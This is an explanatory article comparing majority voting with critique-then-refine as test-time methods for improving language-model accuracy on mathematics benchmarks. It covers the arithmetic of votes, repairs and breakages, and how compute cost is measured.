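# Critique-then-refine versus majority voting for improving language-model answers in mathematics

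## What are majority voting and critique-then-refine?

Majority voting and critique-then-refine are two ways to get more accurate answers from a language model without further training. In majority voting, the model solves the same question several times independently, and a short program returns the most common final answer. In critique-then-refine, the model solves the question once, a critic comments on the solution, and the model rewrites the solution using the comments. Both use more computation than a single attempt. Mathematics is well suited to comparing them because a computer can check a final answer such as 70 or 2/3 against the known one.

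### Sampling, and computation after training

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it gives a score to every token that could come next. Software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random, and the process starts again with that token added to the text. This is sampling. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how varied the draws are. A token with score z_i gets the probability

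$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

As the temperature T approaches 0, the probability of the top-scoring token approaches 1, and the model writes much the same text every time (greedy decoding). At a temperature of 0.7, two runs on the same question can diverge after a few words and reach different answers. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, chose both values by trial, using 0 when the model had one guess and 0.7 when it had a hundred.

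Both methods depend on a chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes between the question and the final answer. Samples differ because the reasoning differs, and a critic needs steps to comment on. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to give only the final answer to school word problems, its accuracy fell from 20.6 to 5.2 per cent. Earlier the same year, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) had found in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* that writing out steps first made their models less accurate on harder problems. Later models do benefit from the steps.

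Majority voting and critique-then-refine are forms of test-time scaling, which *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines as improving a model's performance with additional, controllable computation while its parameters stay frozen. The policy model writes the solutions and any revisions. The critic judges whether a solution is right and comments on it. One model can do both jobs.

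### Majority voting

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, gave majority voting its usual form and its other name, self-consistency. The policy model gets a prompt that elicits a chain of thought and samples N solutions, none of which has any influence on the others. A program then reads off the final answers a_1 to a_N and returns

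$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

The term inside the sum is 1 when the i-th answer equals a and 0 otherwise, so the formula picks the most common answer, even if it has well under half the votes. Only final answers are counted, so two solutions that reach 18 by different reasoning are two votes for 18. Maj@N denotes the accuracy of this procedure, and Pass@1 denotes the accuracy of one sampled solution.

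Majority voting is based on the idea that correct lines of reasoning, however varied, tend to reach the same answer, while mistakes lead to different ones. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability that the model assigned to the solution. With PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model, the best weighting scored 74.1 per cent on school word problems, compared with 74.4 per cent for an unweighted vote. The model assigned nearly the same probability to all its solutions, right or wrong. A probability is a cruder signal than a written critique, but the result is a reason for caution about any method that relies on a model to recognise its own mistakes.

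Voting needs a rule for deciding when two answers are the same. If one solution ends in 0.5 and another in 1/2, a program that compares characters counts them as different answers. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote such rules for grading. Their rules ignore spaces, treat common ways of writing a number as equal, and accept the factors of a polynomial in any order. The same rules can be used to count votes. The formula does not apply to proofs, because they have no short final answer to compare.

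### Critique-then-refine

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, wrote the loop in the form that most later work starts from:

1. The policy model writes a solution y_0 to the question x.
2. The critic reads the question and the current solution y_t, and writes feedback f_t.
3. If the stopping rule applies, the procedure returns y_t.
4. Otherwise the policy model writes a revision, y_{t+1}, from the question and the whole history y_0, f_0, …, y_t, f_t, and the loop returns to step 2.

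The history is included so that the model can avoid repeating earlier mistakes. The rest of the loop can vary. In Self-Refine, the policy model critiques its own answers without outside information, which is called self-critique. Three prompts, each with worked examples, instruct the model to write, comment and revise. Other systems use a separate critic, which may be a larger model or one trained to critique.

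A designer must also decide whether the policy model revises every solution or only those the critic objects to. Revising every solution unnecessarily risks changing correct answers, while revising only after an objection makes the outcome depend on the critic's verdict. The loop typically stops after a fixed number of rounds or when the output no longer changes, according to *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025). Madaan and colleagues allowed at most four rounds and stopped earlier if the feedback included a stop signal. The loop normally returns the last version, but for tasks where quality went up and down between rounds, such as inventing acronyms, they had the model score each version and returned the best.

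### One problem, worked both ways

The first question of the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination asks for the sum of all integer bases b greater than 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base b, 17 means b + 7 and 97 means 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, the number b + 7 must divide 56. The divisors of 56 greater than 7 are 8, 14, 28 and 56, which give b = 1, 7, 21 and 49. Only 21 and 49 exceed 9, so the answer is 70. Art of Problem Solving's *2025 AIME I Problems/Problem 1* has several worked solutions.

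Suppose a policy model samples five solutions:

| Sample | What happens in the solution | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds 21 and 49 | 70 |
| 2 | Drops the condition b > 9 and adds all four bases | 78 |
| 3 | Finds 21 and 49 | 70 |
| 4 | Drops the condition and counts zero and negative bases too | 64 |
| 5 | Overlooks the divisor 28 | 49 |

The answer 70 has two votes and the other three answers have one each, so the vote returns 70, although three of the five solutions are wrong. A solver on the Art of Problem Solving (2025) forum made the fourth slip and reached 64 before noticing the condition.

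Now suppose the policy model writes only the second solution, which ends in 78. A good critic confirms that b + 7 must divide 56, then points out that 1 and 7 must be excluded because the question allows only bases above 9. The policy model rewrites the last step as 21 + 49 and answers 70. Such a change from wrong to right is called a repair. If the critic had approved the solution, the answer would have stayed 78. A change from right to wrong is called a breakage. It can happen if the policy model writes the first solution, which is correct, but the critic marks it wrong (a false alarm) and the revision replaces 70 with another answer.

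### The benchmarks

Five sets of problems recur in the experiments, and they differ a lot in difficulty and size.

- GSM8K, from Cobbe and colleagues, holds about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Its test set has 1,319 questions.
- MATH, from Hendrycks and colleagues, holds 12,500 problems from American school competitions, 5,000 of them for testing, in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. Every solution ends in a boxed answer that a program can find and compare.
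- MATH-500 is a sample of MATH. Lightman and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, moved 4,500 test problems into their training data and kept 500, chosen uniformly at random, for testing.
- AIME is the examination from the worked example. The instructions on Art of Problem Solving's *2025 AIME I Problems* set 15 questions, three hours and an integer from 000 to 999 as every answer. Each year has two papers, so a year's set has 30 questions.
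- OlympiadBench, from He, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *OlympiadBench*, holds 8,476 olympiad and Chinese college-entrance problems in mathematics and physics, in English and Chinese. Its grading program accepts numbers within a small tolerance and tests whether the difference between two formulas simplifies to zero. For its 1,748 proofs He and colleagues found no accurate automatic grader.

The older problem sets quickly became easy for language models. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues reported accuracies between 3.0 and 6.9 per cent on MATH. By early 2024, He and colleagues cited GPT-4 accuracies of 84.3 per cent on MATH and 97.0 per cent on GSM8K, which leave little room for any method to show a gain.

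AIME is harder but very small, so one question is worth 3.3 percentage points. In *Beyond Output Critique*, Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran one round of Self-Refine with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model (one trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers). On the 2025 questions, accuracy rose from 63.3 to 70.0 per cent, with six wrong answers corrected and four right answers made wrong. On the 2024 questions, it fell from 80.0 to 76.7 per cent, with one corrected and two made wrong. Both changes are too small to show much about the method.

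### Where the two methods came from

Cobbe and colleagues trained a second model, a verifier, to estimate the probability that a solution was right. They sampled 100 solutions to each GSM8K question and returned the one the verifier scored highest. They then tried taking a vote among several top-ranked solutions. This worked best with the top three to five of 100 samples, and with about the top 30 of 3,200. The method is a forerunner of the screened vote, a majority vote among the solutions that a critic has judged correct.

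In 2022, Wang and colleagues replaced the verifier with a majority vote. They prompted four families of language model with the handwritten chain-of-thought examples from earlier work and sampled 40 solutions per question at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7. The baseline was a single greedy solution from the same prompt. On GSM8K, voting raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent and that of a late version of OpenAI's GPT-3 from 60.1 to 78.0 per cent. Weak models gained fewer percentage points. UL2, with 20 billion parameters, rose from 4.1 to 7.3 per cent.

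Much of the gain came from the variety of the samples. With LaMDA, another Google model, voting over the greedy answers from 40 shuffled orderings of the prompt's examples gave 19.2 per cent accuracy, against 27.7 per cent for voting over 40 sampled solutions. Accuracy levelled off quickly in most cases as samples were added, and Wang and colleagues advised starting with five or ten. They also found that the share of samples agreeing with the winning answer tracked accuracy closely, so a narrow win suggests that the answer may be wrong.

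Madaan and colleagues published Self-Refine in 2023 and tested it on seven tasks, mostly writing or programming. Their results show why the method attracted so much interest, and why mathematics was the exception. The table gives scores in per cent before and after refinement. For dialogue, the score is the share of comparisons the output won, and for sentence writing, it is the coverage of the required words.

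| Task | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue responses | 36.4 → 63.6 | 40.1 → 59.9 | 25.4 → 74.6 |
| Sentences that must contain given words | 28.0 → 37.0 | 44.0 → 67.0 | 15.0 → 45.0 |
| GSM8K | 64.1 → 64.1 | 74.8 → 75.0 | 92.9 → 93.1 |
| GSM8K, revising only wrong answers | 64.1 → 68.9 | 74.8 → 76.2 | 92.9 → 93.8 |

The 0.2-point gain on 1,319 questions is about three questions. It is smaller than the 1.4-point difference between the two scores the paper reports for the refined GPT-4, which are 93.1 in one table and 94.5 in another.

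The problem was mainly the critic. ChatGPT's feedback on the mathematics solutions was "everything looks good" in 94 per cent of cases, which left the policy model nothing to fix. The last row of the table shows the results when Madaan and colleagues used the answer key to choose which solutions to revise, so that no correct answer could be changed to a wrong one. Accuracy rose, but knowing that an answer was wrong was usually not enough for a model to correct it. GPT-3.5 corrected about one wrong answer in seven, GPT-4 one in eight and ChatGPT one in eighteen.

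An analysis of 70 cases from mathematics and code optimisation, half of them failures, found that faulty feedback caused most of the failures. The feedback put the error in the wrong place in 33 per cent of these and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61 per cent. In the other 6 per cent, the model applied good feedback incorrectly.

Madaan and colleagues also tested refinement by a stronger model. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, solved 24.2 per cent of GSM8K problems alone and 40.5 per cent when ChatGPT wrote both the feedback and the revisions. ChatGPT solved 74.8 per cent when it answered the questions itself, so starting from Vicuna's weak first drafts seems to have lowered its score.

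They tested whether refinement helps only because it produces more text. ChatGPT wrote four outputs without feedback, and human judges preferred the refined output to all four. This test measured preference and did not count matching answers, as majority voting does. Wan and colleagues note that when answers can be counted, voting can beat prompted self-correction once it uses as many samples as self-correction uses steps.

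## How does each method gain or lose right answers?

Majority voting gains right answers when a model's mistakes differ, and loses them when many of its answers share the same mistake. Critique-then-refine gains right answers when it corrects wrong ones, and loses them when it makes right ones wrong. Experimenters can measure the quantities involved and calculate the effect of each method with simple arithmetic.

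### Where a vote ends up

For a given question, let p(a) be the probability that a sampled solution ends in the answer a. If we sample N solutions independently, the share ending in a approaches p(a) as N grows, by the law of large numbers. The most common answer in the sample therefore becomes the one with the highest probability, and voting accuracy on the question approaches 100 per cent if that answer is right and zero if it is wrong.

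Majority voting can find the right answer even when the model gets most attempts wrong. Suppose each sample has a 30 per cent chance of being right and no two wrong samples give the same answer. The right answer then wins once two samples reach it. If ties are broken at random, a vote over five samples is right 54 per cent of the time, a vote over ten 86 per cent, and a vote over twenty 99 per cent.

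Now suppose the right answer has a probability of 40 per cent, one particular wrong answer has 45 per cent, and the remaining 15 per cent is spread across many other answers. A single sample is right more often than before. But voting becomes less accurate as samples are added, because the wrong answer is more likely than the right one. A vote over 100 samples is right only about 29 per cent of the time, and a vote over 1,000 about 4 per cent.

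The two questions differ in how far the right answer leads the most likely wrong answer. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) calls this lead the vote margin. It is positive exactly when the right answer is the most likely one. The number of samples needed to settle a vote is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the margin, so a lead of 5 percentage points needs about 36 times as many samples as a lead of 30.

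Single-sample accuracy therefore does not determine voting accuracy. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, worked out how far apart the two can be. Let R be the number of right answers among k votes, and break ties at random. Then

$$P(R > k-R) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(R = k-R) \;\le\; \text{Maj@}k \;\le\; P(R \ge 2) + \tfrac{1}{k}P(R = 1)$$

The left side is the case where all wrong solutions share one answer, so the right solutions must outnumber all the wrong ones combined. The right side is the case where every wrong solution has a different answer. Every other arrangement falls between the two, because merging two wrong answers can only produce a stronger rival. In one example, 8 of 20 stored solutions are right and a vote uses nine of the 20. The vote succeeds 20.5 per cent of the time if the 12 wrong solutions agree and 97.8 per cent if they all differ.

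Real models fall in between. Bay and Yearick measured where, using a published set of 256 solutions to each MATH-500 question by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small Meta model. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, report that:

- a single sample was right about 27 per cent of the time;
- the vote was right on 45 per cent of questions, and hardly improved beyond 64 samples;
- at least one of the 256 samples was right on 88 per cent of questions;
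- the right answer had more than half of the samples on only 20 per cent of questions.

More than half of the vote's successes therefore came from questions that the model usually got wrong, as in the 30 per cent example. For a further 43 per cent of the questions, the model produced the right answer but the vote discarded it. The vote's limit, which Bay and Yearick call the modal ceiling, is the share of questions whose most likely answer is right. The vote discards fewer right answers when a larger model answers easier questions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 77 per cent on GSM8K with one sample and 87 per cent with a vote, while 10,000 samples contained a right answer to nearly every question.

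How widely wrong answers vary depends on the model as well as the question. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with a reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on.

Voting can also lose right answers when the final answer is extracted from each output. Gui and colleagues regrouped the same MATH-500 outputs from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small Alibaba model, under two extraction rules. Voting accuracy was 54.9 per cent with a mathematical checker. It fell to 37.4 per cent with a rule that accepted only the last boxed expression, which left 36.5 per cent of the outputs without a usable answer.

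### Limits in theory and on small models

*Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some questions, the regret of majority voting stays above a fixed amount however many samples the vote uses. Regret is the difference between the score of the best possible answer and the score of the answer returned. The theorem covers submitting several answers, and ordinary voting is the case where only one is submitted.

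The proof constructs such a question. In its simplest form, the right answer has a probability of one third, and an answer worth half marks has a probability of two thirds. From 38 samples onwards, the expected loss is at least a quarter of full marks. The theorem also covers votes weighted by a perfect grader. For these, the proof gives the half-marks answer a bigger lead, enough to outweigh the extra weight on the right answer.

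This worst-case result guarantees that bad questions exist but does not show how common they are. The weighted version also depends on half marks, which competition answers do not receive. With a perfect grader that gave wrong answers zero weight, the weighted vote would select the right answer whenever it appeared among the samples. For mathematics, the theorem matters mainly as a limit on the plain vote.

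Di and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, on the 2024 AIME questions. Voting accuracy stayed flat as they increased the number of samples from 100 to 2,000. They also tried choosing the answer that scored highest with a reward model, which is trained to score solutions. The accuracy of this method tended to fall with more samples, since a larger pool contains more wrong answers that the reward model overrates.

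Best-of-Majority first drops rare answers, then picks the remaining answer that a reward model scores highest. On MATH-500 it scored between 86.0 and 87.4 per cent, depending on the cutoff for rare answers. Plain voting scored 86.4 per cent and the reward model alone 83.6. The best setting beat voting by one point, or five questions out of 500.

Voting can do worse than a single answer even with few samples. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, compared a five-sample vote with one greedy answer on two models of at most a billion parameters. They ran each model at 16-bit precision and in a compressed 4-bit version, with 200 questions from each of two benchmarks. They counted separately the questions on which the vote turned a wrong answer into a right one and those on which it did the reverse. Four of their eight comparisons, in per cent of questions:

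| Model | Benchmark | Greedy answer | Vote of five | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B, 16-bit | GSM8K | 37.5 | 44.5 | 11.0 | 4.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, 16-bit | GSM8K | 39.0 | 40.5 | 12.0 | 10.5 |
| Gemma-3-1B, 16-bit | MATH-500 | 22.5 | 28.0 | 9.0 | 3.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, 4-bit | MATH-500 | 12.5 | 9.5 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

Voting came out ahead in seven of the eight comparisons, by 1.5 to 7 points, and lost 3 points in the last row. The net changes combine many gains and losses. For example, Qwen's 1.5-point gain on GSM8K came from winning 24 questions and losing 21.

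In 80 to 90 per cent of the losses, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes, short of a majority. In 42 to 67 per cent, the right answer was among the five samples but lost. Compression made the answers more diverse and the winning margins smaller. This evidence is limited, because the 3-point loss amounts to six questions from one run with five samples per question, and the models are very weak at mathematics. Larger models and larger samples should lose fewer answers this way, as Yang, Li and colleagues expect.

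### The arithmetic of refinement

The result of refinement depends on the starting accuracy and on four rates, two for the critic and two for the policy model, rather than on which answer is most likely.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| a | Starting accuracy, before any critique | varies |
| d | Share of wrong answers that the critic flags | 0.8 |
| h | Share of flagged wrong answers that the policy model repairs | 0.3 |
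| f | False-alarm rate, the share of right answers that the critic flags | 0.2 |
| b | Share of falsely flagged answers that the revision breaks | 0.5 |

Take 1,000 answers, of which 600 are right. The critic flags 320 of the 400 wrong ones, and the policy model repairs 96 of those. The critic also flags 120 of the 600 right ones, and the revision breaks 60 of them. That leaves 600 + 96 − 60 = 636 right answers. In general, the new accuracy a′ is

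$$a' = a + (1-a)\,d\,h - a\,f\,b$$

The second term counts the repairs and the third the breakages. A wrong answer that becomes a different wrong answer changes nothing, and neither does a false alarm if the revision arrives at the same right answer. Setting the two terms equal gives the break-even accuracy a*:

$$a^{*} = \frac{dh}{dh + fb}$$

Refinement raises accuracy when a model's starting accuracy, a, is below the break-even point a*, and lowers it when a is above a*. The change is (dh + fb)(a* − a), so its size is proportional to the distance from break-even. With the example values of dh = 0.24 and fb = 0.10, break-even is about 71 per cent. A model that starts at 50 per cent gains 7 points. With the same critic and the same skill at revising, a model that starts at 90 per cent loses 6.6 points, because it has nine right answers to break for every wrong one to repair.

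For a strong policy model, false alarms therefore matter more than missed errors. Catching every wrong answer would raise the example critic's break-even accuracy only from 71 to 75 per cent, while halving its false alarms would raise it to 83. If the model started at 90 per cent accuracy, the critic could flag at most about one right answer in nineteen without lowering accuracy.

The formula also explains why Self-Refine gained almost nothing on GSM8K. The critic approved almost every answer, so d and f were both close to zero. When Madaan and colleagues revised only the wrong answers, they in effect set d to 1 and f to 0, so the share of wrong answers corrected was simply the repair rate h, about one in seven for GPT-3.5.

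An h of 0.3 is generous for self-critique. In the example, the product dh, which is the share of wrong answers corrected, is 24 per cent. In *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026), Self-Refine corrected 17.3 per cent of 393 wrong answers from four models, and a similar method, Self-Reflection, corrected 10.2 per cent. The paper's own verification method corrected 38.7 per cent of the same answers.

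*Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) measured all the rates in one system, though with an old and weak model, LLaMA-2-7B-chat, on the GSM8K test set. A detector flagged solutions that looked wrong, mainly by checking their equations, and the model tried each flagged question again with a diagnosis of the failure. The first attempts were right 27.8 per cent of the time. Of the 540 solutions the detector flagged, 473 were wrong. The retries corrected 58 of the wrong solutions and broke 50 of the 67 right ones, a net gain of eight questions out of 1,319, which chance could easily explain.

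Hegde states the break-even condition in terms of the flagged answers only. If every flagged answer gets a new one, the gain is positive when the share of flags that are correct exceeds

$$\frac{b}{h + b}$$

With an h of 12.3 per cent and a b of 74.6 per cent, that threshold is 85.9 per cent, and the detector reached 87.6 per cent. The same counts give a break-even starting accuracy of about 31 per cent, and the model started just below that.

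Hegde estimates that even a perfect detector with the same 540 retries would have gained only 66 questions, about 5 points, and that doubling the repair rate would have gained as much. Repair was the weak point because most wrong solutions had no local error to fix. In two thirds of them, every equation was true. One question asks how much Janet earns if her ducks lay 16 eggs a day, she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The model multiplied 16 by 3 and, with no arithmetic errors, reached $82 instead of $18. A critic that checks the arithmetic finds no fault in such a solution, and a policy model has to start again to correct it. Hegde expects the formula to carry over to stronger models, but perhaps not the measured rates, because those models make different mistakes.

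Repeating the loop moves accuracy towards the break-even point from either side. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this for a model that reconsiders its last answer again and again. If the rates stay the same in every round, the accuracy after t rounds is

$$a_t = a^{*} - (1 - dh - fb)^t\,(a^{*} - a_0)$$

With the example values, accuracy moves towards about 71 per cent, and each round closes about a third of the remaining gap. Over three rounds, a model that starts at 60 per cent rises to 63.6, 66.0 and 67.5, and a model that starts at 90 per cent falls to 83.4, 79.0 and 76.2.

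Yang, Zhang and colleagues predicted the accuracy curve from a single round and compared it with five real rounds, using eight models and eight datasets. The prediction fitted closely, and accuracy converged to the same value even when they deliberately changed the starting point. However, only one of the datasets, GSM8K, tests mathematics, and the prompt asked the question again without a written critique. Constant rates are also a strong assumption for harder mathematics, where errors that remain after the first round are presumably more difficult to correct.

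### The two methods from the same starting point

At a starting accuracy of 60 per cent, one round of refinement with the example rates gives 63.6 per cent. A vote over three independent samples is a natural comparison, since one round of refinement also produces three texts (a solution, a critique and a revision). By the bounds of Gui and colleagues, the vote gives 64.8 per cent if all wrong answers agree and 74.4 per cent if none do and ties are broken at random, so it is more accurate than refinement in both cases. With more samples, the vote's accuracy would climb towards 100 per cent, while further rounds of refinement would level off at 71 per cent.

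This comparison assumes that all questions are equally hard, so that the model has a 60 per cent chance on each. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard questions. Suppose instead that the model has a 90 per cent chance on half of the questions and a 30 per cent chance on the other half. The average is still 60 per cent, but the results change:

| Method | All questions at 60% | Half at 90%, half at 30% |
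|---|---|---|
| One round of refinement | 63.6 | 63.6 |
| Three votes, wrong answers all agree | 64.8 | 59.4 |
| Three votes, wrong answers all differ | 74.4 | 67.2 |

Refinement is unaffected, because its formula is linear in a. This assumes that the four rates are the same for easy and hard questions, which is doubtful. Voting can now do worse than refinement, and even worse than a single sample. The difference is larger with unlimited samples, where voting would reach 100 per cent if the wrong answers scatter and 50 per cent if they agree.

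Real models resemble the uneven case. Bay and Yearick measured how unevenly a model's success spreads over questions, on a scale from 0, where every question is equally hard, to 1, where the model always solves some questions and never solves the others. They found values between 0.41 and 0.61 for two Llama-3 models on GSM8K and MATH, compared with 0.375 for the mixture above. Any claim that voting beats refinement by a given margin therefore depends on measurements of the particular model and benchmark.

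### What happens when something overrules the vote

A designer can also start with a majority vote and let another procedure overrule it. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) tested three such procedures on 150 competition questions, 30 from each of five contests held in 2025 and 2026. They used three open reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B (R1-8B), OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. Each model's majority vote used 16 solutions per question.

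Averaged over the three models, the vote was right in 78.4 per cent of cases, and the right answer appeared among the 16 solutions in 87.7 per cent. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was present only 43 per cent of the time. That figure is uncertain (95 per cent interval 32 to 56) because the wrong votes came from 57 distinct questions. Even a perfect judge choosing among the sampled answers would have left more than half of the errors in place.

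Ma and Zhang then collected eight more attempts per question using one of the three procedures. They replaced the vote only if at least five of the eight agreed on a different answer, and also tried thresholds of six, seven and eight. As in the repair and breakage formula, they counted the wrong votes corrected separately from the right votes lost.

Adding eight fresh solutions from the same model changed almost nothing. The model wrote them without using the earlier ones, so they came from the same distribution as the original 16. At the lowest threshold, they overruled the vote in 1 per cent of cases and gained 0.7 points. At thresholds of seven or eight, they never overruled it. When the original vote was wrong, the new solutions usually split between several answers (60 per cent of cases) or confirmed the error (31 per cent).

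Executed programs did better. The model wrote eight Python programs that had to compute the answer, for example by exhaustive search, and Ma and Zhang ran them. At a threshold of five, the programs corrected 2.8 wrong votes per 100 cases and spoiled 0.7 right ones. At six, they corrected 2.6 and spoiled none, the largest net gain. Stricter thresholds only reduced the corrections, and at eight the programs changed the outcome on eight distinct questions. Often too few programs gave a usable result. Ma and Zhang did not separate the effect of running the code from that of asking for a different kind of solution.

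In the third procedure, a second model, the helper, supplied the eight attempts. A helper more accurate than the base model corrected 9 wrong votes per 100 cases at the lowest threshold. A less accurate helper lost about as many right answers as it gained, with net changes between −1.2 and +0.5 points, none distinguishable from zero.

The gains from a stronger helper look less impressive when compared with the helper's own majority vote. The table gives accuracy in per cent at the lowest threshold, which was best for these pairs.

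| Base model and helper | Base alone, 16 votes | Base overruled by helper | Helper alone, 8 votes | Helper alone, 16 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B, gpt-oss-20b | 69.6 | 76.7 | 78.0 | 81.3 |
| R1-8B, Qwen3-30B | 69.6 | 83.6 | 84.0 | 84.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B | 81.3 | 86.0 | 84.0 | 84.2 |

In the first two rows, a simple vote among the helper's eight attempts was at least as accurate as the combination, so the weaker model's 16 solutions did not improve accuracy. This is because the rule keeps the weaker model's answer whenever the helper's attempts disagree, which tends to happen on hard questions, where the weaker model is least reliable. Stricter thresholds made this worse. At a threshold of eight, R1-8B with Qwen3-30B as helper scored nearly 14 points below Qwen3-30B alone.

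In the last row, the combination was about 2 points ahead of the stronger model, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.7 points behind to 4.4 ahead. Ma and Zhang conclude that a designer should use the more accurate model directly before adding an override to a weaker one. Their conclusion applies to three models and a set of contest questions that they selected partly because records were available. None of the three procedures showed anyone the original solutions, so the experiment tests second opinions rather than critiques.

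### Right answers that no sample contains

In 12.3 per cent of cases, none of Ma and Zhang's 16 solutions was right, so no method of choosing among them could have helped. This limit applies to majority voting, reward models and critics that only filter the samples. Revision avoids it because the policy model writes a new solution, which can reach an answer that was not in any sample.

Refinement only occasionally finds the right answer when every candidate solution is wrong. *Learning to Refine* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained to read four candidate solutions and write a better one. When all four were wrong, it found the right answer 5.9 per cent of the time. Its main advantage over voting came when one candidate was right, where its accuracy was 60.2 per cent against 18.8 per cent for voting. In *Compute as Teacher* (2025), a model combined several solutions into one.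 On about 1 per cent of all questions, its answer was right although every original solution was wrong.

A fresh attempt can also produce an answer that none of the samples contained, so these successes do not show that reading the earlier solutions helped. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) compared the two approaches directly, using the same model and token limit. When all four candidates were wrong, the model was right 15.5 per cent of the time after reading them and 27.7 per cent of the time when it saw only the question. The wrong solutions apparently drew the model towards the same mistakes. When at least two candidates were right, reading the candidates worked better than starting afresh.

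Revision can also make right answers wrong. If a critic and policy model revised the votes in Ma and Zhang's experiment, where 78.4 per cent were right, and spoiled one right answer in twenty, they would lose 3.9 percentage points. They would have to correct about 18 per cent of the wrong votes to make up the loss. Self-Refine's measured correction rate of 17.3 per cent, on other questions and with other models, would fall slightly short.

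## What does each method cost in inference compute?

One round of critique-then-refine produces up to three texts, so the earlier example compared it with a vote over three samples. But a critique may be half as long as the solution or several times longer. A fairer comparison measures the compute used by refinement in votes, where one vote is the compute needed to sample one solution.

### What the measures count

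The crudest measure is the number of model calls. Self-Refine with three rounds makes seven calls: one solution, three critiques and three revisions. A method that revises many samples before a vote can make 104. Counting calls ignores how long each output is, which favours methods with long critiques. In *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026), the seven-call version generated as many tokens as 4.8 to 6.4 sampled solutions on three small Qwen models, depending on the model and benchmark.

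Mirzaei instead counted generated tokens, including those in critiques the user never sees. This count does not depend on the hardware or on how a provider batches requests. It favours refinement because it excludes the text that a model has to reread.

Critique-then-refine uses more input tokens than voting. The critic reads the question and the solution, and the policy model then reads both again along with the critique. In Self-Refine, the history also grows with every round. In voting, each vote takes only the question as input. Counting input tokens can therefore change the comparison substantially. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), a budget for checking solutions to science questions equaled 8.5 votes when only generated tokens were counted and 19 votes when all tokens were counted.

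Counting floating-point operations (FLOPs), the arithmetic steps a computer carries out, matters when the critic and the policy model differ in size. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) uses the rule of thumb that a model with P parameters needs 2P FLOPs for each token it writes. By this rule, a token from a 70-billion-parameter critic takes ten times as many FLOPs as one from a 7-billion-parameter policy model. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026), the critic is sometimes a probe with only 19 million parameters, whose own compute is negligible.

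Critics also differ in whether they write out their reasoning or only output a score. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, measured the compute used by both kinds on the 2025 AIME questions. Sampling 32 solutions from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took 2.0 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs. Checking each solution once with Heimdall, a critic of the same size that reasons in writing, took another 3.1 × 10¹⁶. A 1.5-billion-parameter scorer added only 2 per cent to the compute used for sampling. A designer can use the scores to choose which solutions to revise, but the policy model gets no written feedback to work from.

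According to Mirzaei, price depends mostly on the number of generated tokens. Voting has an advantage in waiting time because independent samples can run in parallel, while a critic must wait for the solution and a revision must wait for the critique. The hardware limits this advantage. On a single H100 graphics processor, Montgomery and colleagues waited 273 seconds for one solution, 288 for four, 448 for eight and 1,434 for 32. Heimdall took 552 seconds to check one finished solution twice.

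### One round of refinement, in votes

Let S, C and R be the average lengths of a solution, a critique and a revision, in tokens, and let q be the share of solutions that the critic rejects. If the policy model revises only rejected solutions, one round costs

$$1 + \frac{C}{S} + q\,\frac{R}{S}$$

votes. The 1 is the first solution. The critic comments on every solution, so C/S has no factor q.

With S = R = 1,000 tokens, q = 0.6 and a short critique of 500 tokens, a round is equivalent to 1 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 2.1 votes. With a long critique of 3,500 tokens, it is equivalent to 1 + 3.5 + 0.6 = 5.1 votes. Other measures give different numbers for the same two rounds. The table assumes a 100-token question and, in the price row, that an output token costs five times as much as an input token.

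| Measure | Short critique | Long critique |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Generated tokens | 2.1 | 5.1 |
| Generated and input tokens | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| Price | 2.5 | 5.8 |
| FLOPs for generated tokens, critic ten times larger | 6.6 | 36.6 |
| FLOPs for generated tokens, critic ten times smaller | 1.7 | 2.0 |

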